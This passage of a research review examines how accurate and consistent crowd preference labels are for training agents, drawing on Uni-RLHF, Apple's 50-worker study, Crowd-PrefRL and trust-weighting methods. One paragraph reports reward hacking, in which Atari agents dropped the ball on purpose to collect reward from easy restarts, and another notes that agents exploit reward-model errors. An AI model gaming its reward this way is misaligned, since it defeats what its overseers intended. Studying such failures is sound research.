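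Each worker received a description of the task with rules for judging it and five example pairs that the researchers had labelled and analysed in detail. For Atari games, the researchers also asked workers to play the game for at least ten minutes, twice as long as the contractors had to in 2017.

The rules were fairly specific. For the two-legged Walker, workers had to prefer a robot that walked normally over one about to fall, even if the unsteady one had gone further. If both walked normally, they had to prefer the one that had gone further. Workers also read in the description that the robot should use little energy, but none of the rules mentioned energy, and workers couldn't see it in the clips. On a straight road, they had to prefer the faster car if the average speeds differed by more than 3 metres per second, which is hard to judge by eye.

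During the work, the researchers looked for common misunderstandings and improved the descriptions. They also mixed in pairs that experts had labelled, and discarded workers' labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

To test these steps, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 segments of a car turning left at a junction. Crowd workers then labelled segments from the same task. Some workers saw only the description, some also saw the worked examples, and some had the examples and had their labels filtered. Accuracy improved significantly at each step, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

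The 98% is a good result for the whole procedure, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of an ordinary crowd, because the filter removes labels for disagreeing with experts. Suppose five workers agree with the experts on 98%, 96%, 85%, 70% and 61% of pairs, an average of 82%. If the researcher drops everyone below 90%, the average rises to 97%, although no worker has become better at judging clips. The turning car was also only one of 30 tasks, and its rules often gave a clear answer. For example, a car that crashes loses to one that doesn't. Agreement may well be lower when workers have to judge whether a robot is "walking abnormally".

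### Agents trained on crowd and synthetic labels

Yuan and colleagues then compared agents trained on the crowd's labels, on labels from a synthetic labeller, and on the task's true reward. The agents used three standard algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) to learn from fixed sets of recorded runs, without practising in the environment. The researchers used two kinds of reward model, a simple network that scores each step separately and a transformer that takes the rest of the clip into account.

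The table gives average scores over nine sets of recordings of simulated robots that walk, hop or run. An agent that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Algorithm and reward model | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| IQL, transformer | 82 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL, simple network | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| CQL, transformer | 78 | 52 | 56 |
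| TD3BC, simple network | 76 | 75 | 52 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 76 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL, the most reliable of the three algorithms, crowd labels worked almost exactly as well as synthetic ones. With TD3BC, the same crowd labels did much worse than synthetic ones under one reward model and clearly better under the other. Results on individual tasks varied even more. On one set of Hopper recordings, IQL scored 87 with crowd labels and the simple network, but 23 with the same labels and the transformer. An agent's score is therefore a poor measure of label quality unless the researcher tries several ways of learning from the labels.

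The Atari results, averaged over three runs, show the game score and its standard deviation.

| Game | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,301 ± 313 |

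Yuan and colleagues say that crowd labels consistently beat synthetic ones on these games, and suggest that people notice details a simple score leaves out. Agents trained on crowd labels did have higher average scores on every game, but on Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Only the results on Breakout and perhaps Qbert support the claim. Even on Breakout, the agent trained on crowd labels earned less than half as many points on average as the one trained on the true reward.

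On the driving tasks, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for synthetic labels and 70% for a reward function that the researchers had carefully built from eight factors. The biggest advantage was on the left turn, where the success rates were 70% for crowd labels, 52% for synthetic labels and 53% for the hand-built reward. In one example, the car trained on crowd labels waited behind another vehicle at the junction, while the car trained on the hand-built reward ran into it. The "true" reward here was only the researchers' attempt to describe good driving, so a label that contradicts it isn't necessarily wrong. But as with the upright Ant in 2017, some of the credit belongs to the crowd's written instructions, which put reaching the destination and avoiding collisions first.

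The researchers relied on people's judgement to assess behaviour that has no score. They trained a Walker on comparisons of named qualities, including how human its movement looked, and set it to three levels of "humanness". All five evaluators, who didn't know the settings, correctly identified the most human-like video, and four of them identified the least human-like. The result is encouraging but rests on only three videos.

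### When an agent hardly needs the labels

An agent's performance is an especially weak test of label accuracy when the agent learns from recordings. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that if every recorded run shows an expert, the algorithms largely copy the expert regardless of the reward. A good score is then weak evidence that the reward model or the labels used to train it are accurate.

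In some *Uni-RLHF* tests, agents scored about the same with the true reward, synthetic labels and crowd labels. With IQL and expert recordings of a robot hand opening a door, the scores were 107, 105 and 106. Training another agent on the same recordings with every reward set to zero can show whether the labels contributed anything. The main comparisons in *Uni-RLHF* don't include such an agent, but Zhou and Biyik's tests do. Their experiments used synthetic labels, and agents scored similarly even when their reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted the labels.

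### Reward models that fit the crowd badly

Measuring how well a reward model predicts new labels avoids this problem. Zhou and Biyik tested five methods that estimate a reward model's uncertainty and use the estimate to choose pairs. On 12 tasks, each method started with eight labels and then received 60 more. With synthetic labels, three of the five learned significantly faster when they chose pairs by information gain than when they chose them at random.

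They repeated the test with crowd labels that they credit to Yuan and colleagues. None of the five methods predicted the new labels well, and none did better when it chose its own pairs.

This seems to conflict with *Uni-RLHF*, which reports that choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing at random. The researchers collected 100 new labels for each selection method. Agents scored 63 with disagreement and 43 with random pairs on a set of Hopper recordings, and 64 and 47 on a maze task. But the random result for the maze may be a copying error, because its average and standard deviation match, to the second decimal, those the paper gives elsewhere for a different algorithm with the full set of labels. Without the maze, the comparison rests on one task with three runs per method. Both papers' results could also be right, since *Uni-RLHF* scored agents and the other paper scored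 predictions.

Zhou and Biyik say that the poor fit is likely due to the labels coming from a crowd, whose members may have different preferences. Their five methods all look for a single reward function. If half of the workers value speed and the other half value stability, no single function will predict everyone's choices. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they didn't test it, and there are at least three other possible explanations:

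- Workers may simply have made many mistakes.
- The program that produced the synthetic labels used the same choice formula that the methods assume, so those labels were bound to fit well. People may choose in some other way, for example by regret.
- The methods expect one clip to win, but the Uni-RLHF workers could also answer "equal".

Showing workers the same pair twice would help to separate the first explanation from the conjecture about differing preferences. If each worker gives the same answer both times but workers disagree with each other, they probably want different things or understand the rules differently. If workers also contradict themselves, many of the answers are probably guesses or slips. Even careful volunteers were sometimes inconsistent in the FARPLS study, where those who watched plain videos gave the same answer to 79% of repeated pairs.

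### Fifty workers for every pair

The most detailed study of how crowd labels differ from synthetic ones is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). The Apple researchers recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform. The only skill they required was reading English. The workers gave roughly 280,000 answers about a simulated Walker that was learning to stand, walk or run.

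Each task had ten rounds of labelling. The program chose 200 pairs of clips per round, and 50 workers judged each pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the reward model trained on 100 of the labelled pairs. A separate agent learned from synthetic labels on the same schedule. Nobody could judge the same pair twice, so the study can't measure how consistent each worker's own answers were.

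In the first round, the three agents had not yet learned anything about their tasks, so workers judged the same 200 pairs for each. The synthetic labeller also judged these pairs, so this round gives the fairest comparison between it and the workers. The agents' scores in the table are relative to an agent trained on the true reward for the same length of time, which would score 1.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
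|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label matched the synthetic label, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Agent trained on crowd labels, after first round | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Agent trained on synthetic labels, after first round | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Agent trained on crowd labels, after labelling ended | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Agent trained on synthetic labels, after labelling ended | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

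The majority vote of 50 workers matched the synthetic labels on 58% to 75% of pairs, which looks low. If each worker were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, so random mistakes can't explain this many mismatches. Ties account for some of them, because the crowd called some pairs equal and the synthetic labeller never did. If the crowd had called a quarter of the pairs equal, the match couldn't have exceeded 75%, even if every other label had agreed.

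Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties explain why the crowd's labels produced better agents after the first round. When two robots are both flailing on the ground, the synthetic labeller picks the one with more reward, however small the difference, and that choice counts as a full vote in the choice formula. A crowd that calls the clips equal avoids this exaggeration. The score of 1.01 for running is less impressive than it looks, though, because an agent trained on the true reward had probably learned little about running by that stage either.

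The crowd-trained agents performed about as well as those trained on synthetic labels until the last round of labels, at step 190,000. They then fell behind, most of all on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the behaviour is close to the goal. That may be so, but both sets of agents then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels, which is when agents tend to exploit errors in a reward model. The synthetic labels led to reward models that held up better during this period, but the results don't show that the last round of human labels caused the difference. The two kinds of agent also produced different clips after the first round, so part of the difference could come from what each labeller had to judge.

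### High agreement and a worse agent

Agreement among the workers rose across the three tasks, from a κ of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If two workers would agree 40% of the time by chance, these values correspond to actual agreement of 46% and 67%. A researcher who tracked only κ would have concluded that the labels were improving, but the agents trained on them started ahead of those trained on synthetic labels and finished behind.

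Crowd workers can miss details that define the behaviour they are judging. They were asked to pick the better example of walking, but the "walking" agent ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once. The "running" agent may have kept a foot on the ground, which would mean the two tasks had swapped results. Workers watching a short clip of an animated figure are unlikely to check whether both feet leave the floor, and most probably judged whether the figure moved forward in a controlled way.

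Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether they could use agreement to pick the best labels for training. They trained agents on 100 pairs from the first round, choosing either those with the most agreement, those with the least, or a random set.

| Pairs used for training | Run | Walk | Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least agreement | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Random | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Most agreement | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

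The least-agreed pairs were the worst choice on every task, so disagreement indicates a problem. But random pairs beat the most-agreed ones on standing and walking, probably because people agree most about obvious pairs, and a reward model learns too little from those alone. After the researchers removed 27 pairs that workers couldn't label, 173 remained, so the most-agreed and least-agreed sets shared 27 pairs. This overlap may make the difference between high and low agreement look smaller in the table than it is.

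### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues report that their contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels, but don't explain how they decided what counted as a mistake. To measure the effect of random mistakes, they trained agents on nine Atari games using a synthetic labeller that gave wrong answers at various rates.

Error rates like the contractors' made little difference on most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where results were significantly worse. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips tie, and the reward model has only a few labels from which to learn what earns points. An error in one of those labels therefore has a larger effect.

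Comparing the contractors' reward models with the real scores also showed that, in Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors' penalty for deaths made the agent passive.

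Workers might make 1,000 comparisons between a clip in which the agent scores a point and one in which it only returns the ball. If they want the agent to score but choose the wrong clip 10% of the time, they will pick the scoring clip about 900 times, and the reward model will still learn that scoring is better. If they consistently prefer a safe return, they will pick the return all 1,000 times. Their labels will agree perfectly, and collecting another 1,000 will only make the reward model more confident. Testing a method with simulated noise can therefore show that it copes with careless workers, but not with workers who share a different idea of the task.

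Whether such a shared idea is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. The Pong contractors were wrong by the game's score, but their labels would be better than the score if a robot's owner wanted it to keep a rally going with a child.

### Who remains after the checks

Many studies describe their workers as non-experts but use only the labels of those who pass a test. In two experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Prolific participants only had to judge a delivery van's routes, yet 19 of 49 (39%) failed the checks in one and 33 of 60 (55%) in the other.

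It made sense to exclude people who didn't understand the task, because the researchers wanted to know how people turn a set of rewards into choices, and someone who doesn't know that hitting a sheep costs $50 can't help answer that. But the results then describe people who learn such rules quickly, and don't show how the first 60 people to accept a company's job would label the same clips. Filtering also makes labels more expensive. If the researcher pays all 60 people and can use the labels of only 27, each usable worker costs 2.2 times the advertised fee.

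A researcher can test whether workers understand the task, for example by asking what a sheep costs, without influencing what they think of a route. The Uni-RLHF filter instead tested whether workers' choices agreed with those of experts. This is fine when the experts know the right answer and need many more labels like their own. It is a poor way to find out what the public wants, because the filter can't distinguish people who want something different from the experts from people who make mistakes, and it removes both.

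"Non-expert" can therefore mean very different things. The Minecraft judges in *BEDD* had completed at least 10,000 paid tasks and passed a quiz about the game. The Uni-RLHF workers had never studied robotics, but they had detailed rules, worked examples and a filter that compared them with experts. The crowd in the Apple study was most like the general public, and the researchers needed 50 answers per pair to produce one label. These studies support the claim that people without technical training can provide useful labels after some preparation and selection, but they give much less support to the idea that anybody can.

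Commercial accounts tend to leave out the figures needed to judge how accurate and consistent crowd labels are. Rapidata, a company that sells crowd labels, describes in *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback* how it trained an agent to land a simple simulated spacecraft. The crowd gave 500 labels at the start and 200 more after every 500,000 training steps, for a total of 4,300 over 10 million steps. Workers first practised on seven example pairs and received real pairs only if they did well enough.

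Rapidata says the agent consistently landed slowly by the end. It suggests that the built-in reward would have produced a less cautious landing because that reward discourages use of the main engine. But the company doesn't report a success rate, a comparison run with the built-in reward, the number of workers, how many failed the practice pairs, or any measure of accuracy or agreement. The demonstration makes it plausible that a quickly recruited crowd can train an agent on an easy task, but Rapidata has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

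The company asked workers which craft was "more likely to land on the legs slowly", so they were predicting what would happen after the clip. A worker could correctly pick a craft that was well under control but still high above the ground. The 2017 method, which the company followed, would treat that choice as evidence that the clip itself contained a lot of reward. The agent seems to have learned well enough anyway, as the delivery van often did.

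### Answers from AI tools

All four measures assume that the answers come from people. The estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models comes from a text summarisation task, where pasting a paragraph into a chatbot saves several minutes of writing. Workers would have little reason to use a chatbot to compare two clips, because recording and uploading the clips takes longer than watching them and clicking. The 46% therefore can't serve as an estimate for video labels.

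A worker who lets an AI agent control the browser avoids this inconvenience, however. The agent can answer hundreds of comparisons while the worker does something else. Vision-language models can already choose between clips, and researchers have used them in place of people to do so. Written reasons are at greater risk than clicks because a chatbot can produce a plausible sentence about smooth movement without seeing either clip.

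AI-generated answers could also distort the measures. If 20 workers all rely on the same model, their answers will probably agree more than those of 20 people, and the model may give the same answer when a pair comes up again. Agreement and self-consistency would rise, and a researcher might conclude that the workers were careful. Accuracy could go up or down, depending on how well the model understands the task. Good answers from a model may be acceptable for training a robot to put a can in a bin. But they are a poor substitute for asking people how close they want a robot to come to them, even if the model usually guesses right.

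## Checking, combining and modelling crowd labels

Researchers can screen workers before using their labels, have several workers vote on the same pair of clips, or have the algorithm estimate how reliable each worker is. Screening can catch a mistake that most of the crowd makes if the researcher knows to look for it, but voting and reliability estimates can't, because they assume that most of the crowd is right.

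### Tests, obvious pairs and repeats

In a comprehension test, workers answer questions about the task before labelling starts, such as which way the robot should move or what the penalty is for a collision. The test catches people who skipped or misread the instructions. It doesn't show whether workers will still be paying attention at the fortieth pair, and a badly designed test is easy to pass by luck. Somebody who guesses on five true-or-false questions gets at least four right 19% of the time. With four options per question, the chance drops to 1.6%. An AI agent that answers on a worker's behalf would probably pass either version, because the questions are ordinary text.

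A researcher can check workers' attention during the task by including some pairs of clips with an obvious answer, such as a robot walking normally and a robot lying on its back. This table shows who passes if the researcher requires nine correct answers out of ten.

| Worker | Right on an obvious pair | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with occasional slips | 95% | 91% |
| Clicks at random on 30% of pairs | 85% | 54% |
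| Clicks at random on every pair | 50% | 1% |
| Thinks the question is which clip is worse | 5% | Almost 0% |

The check removes nearly all random clickers and everyone who misunderstands the question as its opposite. But it lets through about half of the workers who pay attention only some of the time, and rejects one careful worker in eleven. It also measures attention more than judgement, since a worker who can tell walking from lying down can still overlook a light collision. Harder check pairs would test judgement, but like the Uni-RLHF filter, they would also remove honest disagreement.

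Showing a worker the same pair twice checks their consistency without needing a known answer. Suppose a worker follows their own view on 90% of pairs and slips on the rest. They give the same answer twice if they follow their view both times or slip both times, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of repeats. A worker who clicks at random gives the same answer on 50%. A strict cutoff would be unfair, because a worker who contradicts themselves on 18% of repeats may be slipping only 10% of the time.

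When the program repeats a pair, it should swap left and right, so that a worker who always clicks left contradicts themselves every time instead of getting a perfect consistency score. Repeats still miss workers who consistently apply the wrong rule or remember their earlier answer. Inconsistent answers to repeats are also a useful sign of tiredness, which is how FARPLS used them.

None of these checks would catch a worker who takes a hovering robot hand for a real grasp.

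### Several workers for each pair

Suppose three workers judge the same pair, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five workers, it is right 94.2% of the time.

A researcher can get the three-worker result with fewer answers by asking two workers first and a third only if they disagree. Two such workers disagree on 32% of pairs, so this takes an average of 2.32 answers per pair instead of three.

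These gains depend on workers making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the camera angle misleads everybody on 20% of pairs, and everybody is right on the rest. Each worker is still right 80% of the time, but a vote never changes the answer. In the middle row of the table, the camera misleads everybody on 10% of pairs, and workers make independent mistakes on the others.

| Source of the mistakes | One worker | Majority of three | Majority of five |
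|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Half slips, half a shared bad view | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| A shared bad view | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the mixed case, adding workers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Voting can also make labels worse. If a misleading clip gives each worker only a 40% chance of getting the pair right, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three workers and 32% with five.

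Even when workers make mistakes independently, three answers about one pair of clips usually give a reward model less information than one answer about each of three pairs. In the next table, a researcher collects 300 answers, and workers are right 80% of the time. The table shows the information gained about which clip in each pair is better, assuming that the reward model can't yet predict this for any pair.

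| Use of 300 answers | Pairs covered | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per pair | 300 | 240 | 60 | 83 bits |
| Three per pair, only the majority kept | 100 | 90 | 10 | 52 bits |
| Three per pair, every answer kept | 100 | 240 | 60 | 59 bits |

Majority labels from three votes per pair look cleaner, but the same number of votes covers only a third as much behaviour. Discarding the individual votes also hides whether the result was 3–0 or 2–1. Reward models are fairly robust to random mistakes, so labelling new pairs is normally better for training than relabelling old ones. Repeated labelling makes more sense when clips are scarce, as with a real robot, when the labels will serve as a test set, or when a single mistake can do a lot of harm, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

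A plain vote also has the weakness of counting every worker equally. If one worker is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 81.6% of the time. The researcher would do better to use only the first worker's labels, though identifying the most accurate worker is difficult.

### Reliability from agreement alone

Workers' agreement with one another can reveal their accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers. Let a be a worker's accuracy, and let r = 2a − 1, which is 1 for a perfect worker and 0 for one who guesses. If mistakes are independent, workers i and j agree on a share of pairs equal to

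agreement = (1 + rᵢ × rⱼ) / 2

The workers in the last example have r values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The first agrees with each of the others on 59% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. A researcher who knows only these agreement rates can calculate the first worker's accuracy. The rates correspond to products of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04 for the three pairs of r values. The first worker's r² is therefore 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04, or 0.81, which gives an r of 0.9 and an accuracy of 95%.

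Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use this idea to train agents. Their algorithm repeats five steps.

1. The program selects pairs of segments on which its reward models disagree, and every worker labels every pair. It records +1 for the first segment and −1 for the second.
2. It calculates the covariance between each two workers' answers, which measures how closely the answers move together.
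3. It finds the leading eigenvector of the table of covariances. This is a list of weights, one per worker, that best accounts for the overall pattern. Workers who tend to agree with other reliable workers get large weights.
4. For each pair, it multiplies each answer by the worker's weight and adds up the results. A positive total means that the first segment wins.
5. Training then continues as usual, with these combined labels in place of one person's answers.

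Ideally, the weights are proportional to r. In the example they would be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, so the good worker would outvote the other two together.

The agreement rates would be the same if every worker were wrong as often as they are now right, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The algorithm therefore relies on most workers aiming at the right goal, and it can't detect when the whole crowd has misread the question.

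Chhan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated workers. Most of the workers had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the range of 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found in people. They generated 100 crowds of each size, with 7, 11 or 15 workers. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points, and nearly always more accurate than the best single worker's labels. The advantage grew as the workers' error rates became more varied, which makes sense because workers who are equally accurate should be weighted equally.

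They then trained agents on three simulated robot tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15. For the first crowd, the weighted labels had about 4 points less error than the majority vote, and the agents trained on them did better on all three tasks. On two of the tasks, they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. For the second crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, and the agents performed similarly. The researchers had picked the first crowd because it favoured their method, so a typical crowd would probably gain less from weighting.

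The method also requires many answers: 10,500 for 15 workers to label 700 pairs. Chhan and colleagues don't compare this with labelling 10,500 pairs once each, which would be the relevant comparison for a researcher on a budget. They leave letting workers skip pairs and testing the method with people to future work.

### Asking the crowd about uncertain actions

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate trainers' reliability while choosing what to ask them. The trainers judge single actions as right or wrong rather than comparing clips, and their feedback supplements a reward function the agent already has.

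Let C be the probability that a trainer judges an action correctly, and let Δ be the number of times the trainer has called an action right minus the number of times they have called it wrong. The feedback multiplies the action's weight in the agent's choice by

(C / (1 − C))^Δ

Suppose a trainer has called an action right twice and never wrong, so that Δ is 2.

| Trainer's reliability | Effect on the action's weight |
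|---|---|
| 90% | Multiplied by 81 |
| 60% | Multiplied by 2.25 |
| 50% | No change |
| 30% | Multiplied by 0.18 |

Praise from a trainer who is wrong more often than right makes the agent less likely to repeat the action. To estimate C, how often each trainer is right, the algorithm estimates which actions are best, checks how often each trainer agrees with that estimate, adjusts the trainers' influence, and repeats.

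After a round of practice, the algorithm requests the trainers' feedback on the agent's actions where there is most uncertainty about whether the action was best. With four possible actions, uncertainty is highest for an action with a 25% chance of being best.

The trainers in the tests were simulated. In a small Pacman-like game, an agent that assumed 80% reliability did badly when the true reliability was 60% or less, while an agent that estimated reliability did well at every level tested. When the true reliability was 80%, the fixed assumption worked better. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random is also a fixed guess.

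The main tests used four trainers with reliabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. In one task, the agent chose insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The table shows the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
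| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

More than 70% of each improvement came from having feedback at all, and the rest came from choosing which questions to ask. In the grid games, choosing the questions helped most where the agent had to pass through a particular spot to succeed. It made little difference in a taxi game with many good routes. Erskine and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their learning algorithm also keeps a separate entry for every situation and action, so it wouldn't scale to a robot that learns from camera images.

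### Trusting, ignoring or inverting each worker

A method from 2026 estimates reliability from clip comparisons without needing more than one answer per pair. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α for each worker to the usual choice formula:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R₁ − R₂)))

As before, R₁ and R₂ are the summed scores of clips 1 and 2. If R₁ is 1 higher than R₂, a worker with an α of 1 has a predicted 73% chance of picking clip 1. With an α of 0, the chance is 50%, so the worker's answers don't affect the scores. With an α of −1, the chance is 27%, and choosing clip 2 raises clip 1's score.

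The algorithm learns the trust values and the reward model at the same time. All workers start with equal trust and the reward model initially scores everything zero, so the first adjustment follows the majority. After that, a worker's trust rises if their choices tend to match the model's scores and falls below zero if their choices tend to contradict them. If the choices are unrelated to the scores, trust drifts towards zero.

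Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The labels alone therefore can't be used to tell which version is right, so the result has to depend on the majority of workers. In 200 tests with three reliable simulated workers and one who always answered backwards, the scores had the correct sign every time, but they were reversed every time when three workers answered backwards and only one was reliable. The result also depends on the reward model starting with neutral scores. When it started with large random scores, only 36% of tests with three reliable workers succeeded.

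Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents on simulated robots, again with simulated workers. When one worker in four answered backwards, the agent succeeded in about 85% of attempts to sweep an object into a hole with a robot arm, compared with roughly half that for the best rival method. On a running task, the agent scored about 800, compared with at most 570 for the rivals. When the fourth worker guessed instead, the rivals did much better and the gap shrank. The rival methods are meant to detect individual bad labels, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they were not designed for workers who are always wrong.

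A worker who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses, because the program can reverse the wrong answers. An agent trained on 500 comparisons from two reliable workers, two who guessed and one who answered backwards scored 533 on a walking task. When a third guesser replaced the worker who answered backwards, the score was 263.

This approach needs only one answer per pair, so it suits a crowd much better than one in which everybody labels everything. But the robot tests used only four or five workers, so each gave a large share of the labels. A worker who labels only ten pairs is much harder to assess, because someone guessing gets at least eight right 5% of the time. A single trust value also can't describe a worker who judges walking well but grasping badly.

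Few real workers probably answer backwards all the time. Those who misread the question would fail a check with obvious pairs, and the researcher could ask them about it. Saboteurs are possible but probably rare. A worker who consistently contradicts the majority more likely wants something different.

### Error and disagreement

Suppose 60 out of 100 workers choose a fast robot over a slow, careful one. The other 40 may also want the fast robot but have misjudged the clips, or they may really prefer the careful one. The vote is the same either way, but correcting their answers would be sensible in the first case and would discard their real preferences in the second.

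Some research on "diverse" preferences covers only the first case. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated 100 annotators for each task. The annotators varied in how randomly they chose, how much weight they gave to the end of a segment, how often they made mistakes and how readily they called two segments equal. But they all answered from the same true reward, so they differed only in how well they reported it.

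Xue and colleagues' method forces the reward model's internal description of each step to stay close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution, which keeps the scores within a narrow range and stops contradictory labels from shifting them too much. It also combines several reward models and gives more weight to the more confident ones. On a walking task, a standard agent scored about 1,000 with perfect labels and about half that with the mixed annotators. The new method recovered nearly all of the loss. This is good evidence that a reward model can be made more robust to careless labelling, but the method can't help when people want different things, which Xue and colleagues describe as a separate problem.

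Patterns across many pairs can help tell the two cases apart. The agreement formula implies that two workers who both do better than guessing and make independent mistakes must agree on more than half of the pairs. If two groups agree with each other on fewer than half, they probably have different goals, or one group has the task backwards.

Chhan and colleagues used their weights to look for such groups. They simulated 15 workers who watched the Hopper, of whom 11 wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. From 100 pairs, the algorithm separated the two groups at a weight of about zero. In a larger crowd of 150, with 40 in the minority, a standard clustering method identified two groups and sorted the workers into them. When the researchers then combined the labels within each group, the error rate was about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

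After the robot had practised for longer, the labels no longer distinguished the two groups. When the robot went further, it now also tended to jump higher, so both groups picked the same clips. People who pick the same clips may therefore still want different things, and they could disagree again as soon as the robot has to give up height for speed.

The Hopper test also shows a danger in reliability weights. A negative weight reverses a worker's votes, so if the program doesn't check for groups first, votes from people who want a high jump will count against jumping. Trust values would probably have the same effect.

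Once a researcher has found two groups, no statistical method can determine whose wishes the robot should follow. Suppose the 60 workers who like speed and the 40 who like care would value three kinds of behaviour as follows.

| Behaviour | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | Value to the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
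| Slow | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 |

A majority vote picks the fast robot, the highest average picks the medium one, and a rule that protects the less satisfied group picks the slow one. The last two rules need everyone's values to be on a common scale, but clip comparisons don't show whether one person's 9 means as much as another's.

Chhan and colleagues describe three later methods that handle this differently. A 2023 method by Siththaranjan and colleagues learns a range of possible scores for each behaviour instead of a single score. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) is designed to maximise the satisfaction of whoever is worst off. Poddar and colleagues (2024) infer rewards that vary by user, but Chhan and colleagues report that this method used 7,500 pairs per user. At 4 seconds per answer, each person would need more than eight hours to label them.

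### Vision-language models as labellers

A researcher can also replace the crowd with a vision-language model. The DAPPER project asked GPT-5 the same kind of question about a robot's posture that its five human participants had answered. GPT-5 received only three still frames from each three-second video, with the robot's body marked in red.

Kadokawa and colleagues found that vision-language models rarely answer that they can't decide. They therefore instructed GPT-5 to run a statistical test on its measurements and to answer "Can't decide" if the test showed no significant difference.

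| | Standard choice of pairs | DAPPER's choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 46.9% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy when it decided | 61.9% | 84.7% |
| Correct labels per 100 questions | 33 | 65 |
| Wrong labels per 100 questions | 20 | 12 |

The agent learned almost nothing from the standard pairs but reached the target posture with DAPPER's pairs, which differed more clearly. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the five people, who judged different pairs and watched whole videos. The instructions may have caused many of the undecided answers, because a test on three frames per video will miss many real differences.

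Vision-language models, like people, tend to struggle to compare similar trajectories. In *PRIMT* (2025), their accuracy, measured against labels from human experts, generally rose as the two trajectories became easier to tell apart by eye.

*Robometer* (2026) describes a newer model trained specifically to compare whole robot videos. On pairs that differed in quality, its average accuracy was 27.0% higher than that of an older method that uses a general-purpose model to compare only the final frames. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the special training and how much from using the rest of the video.

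Machine labellers may also be biased towards one position, so researchers need to check for this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small models on pairs of still images. The models did better than chance on most tasks, but on four robot-arm tasks, at least 80% of their labels favoured the second image. The models may be biased towards the second position, or the second image may have been better more often. Showing each pair in both orders would distinguish these explanations, just as swapping left and right reveals workers who always click on one side.

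Asking the same model several times is a poor substitute for asking several workers, because its mistakes are likely to recur. The vote will therefore behave more like the bottom row of the voting table than the top row. A human crowd could label a sample of the same pairs to reveal such mistakes, and the researcher could estimate a trust value for the model as if it were another worker.

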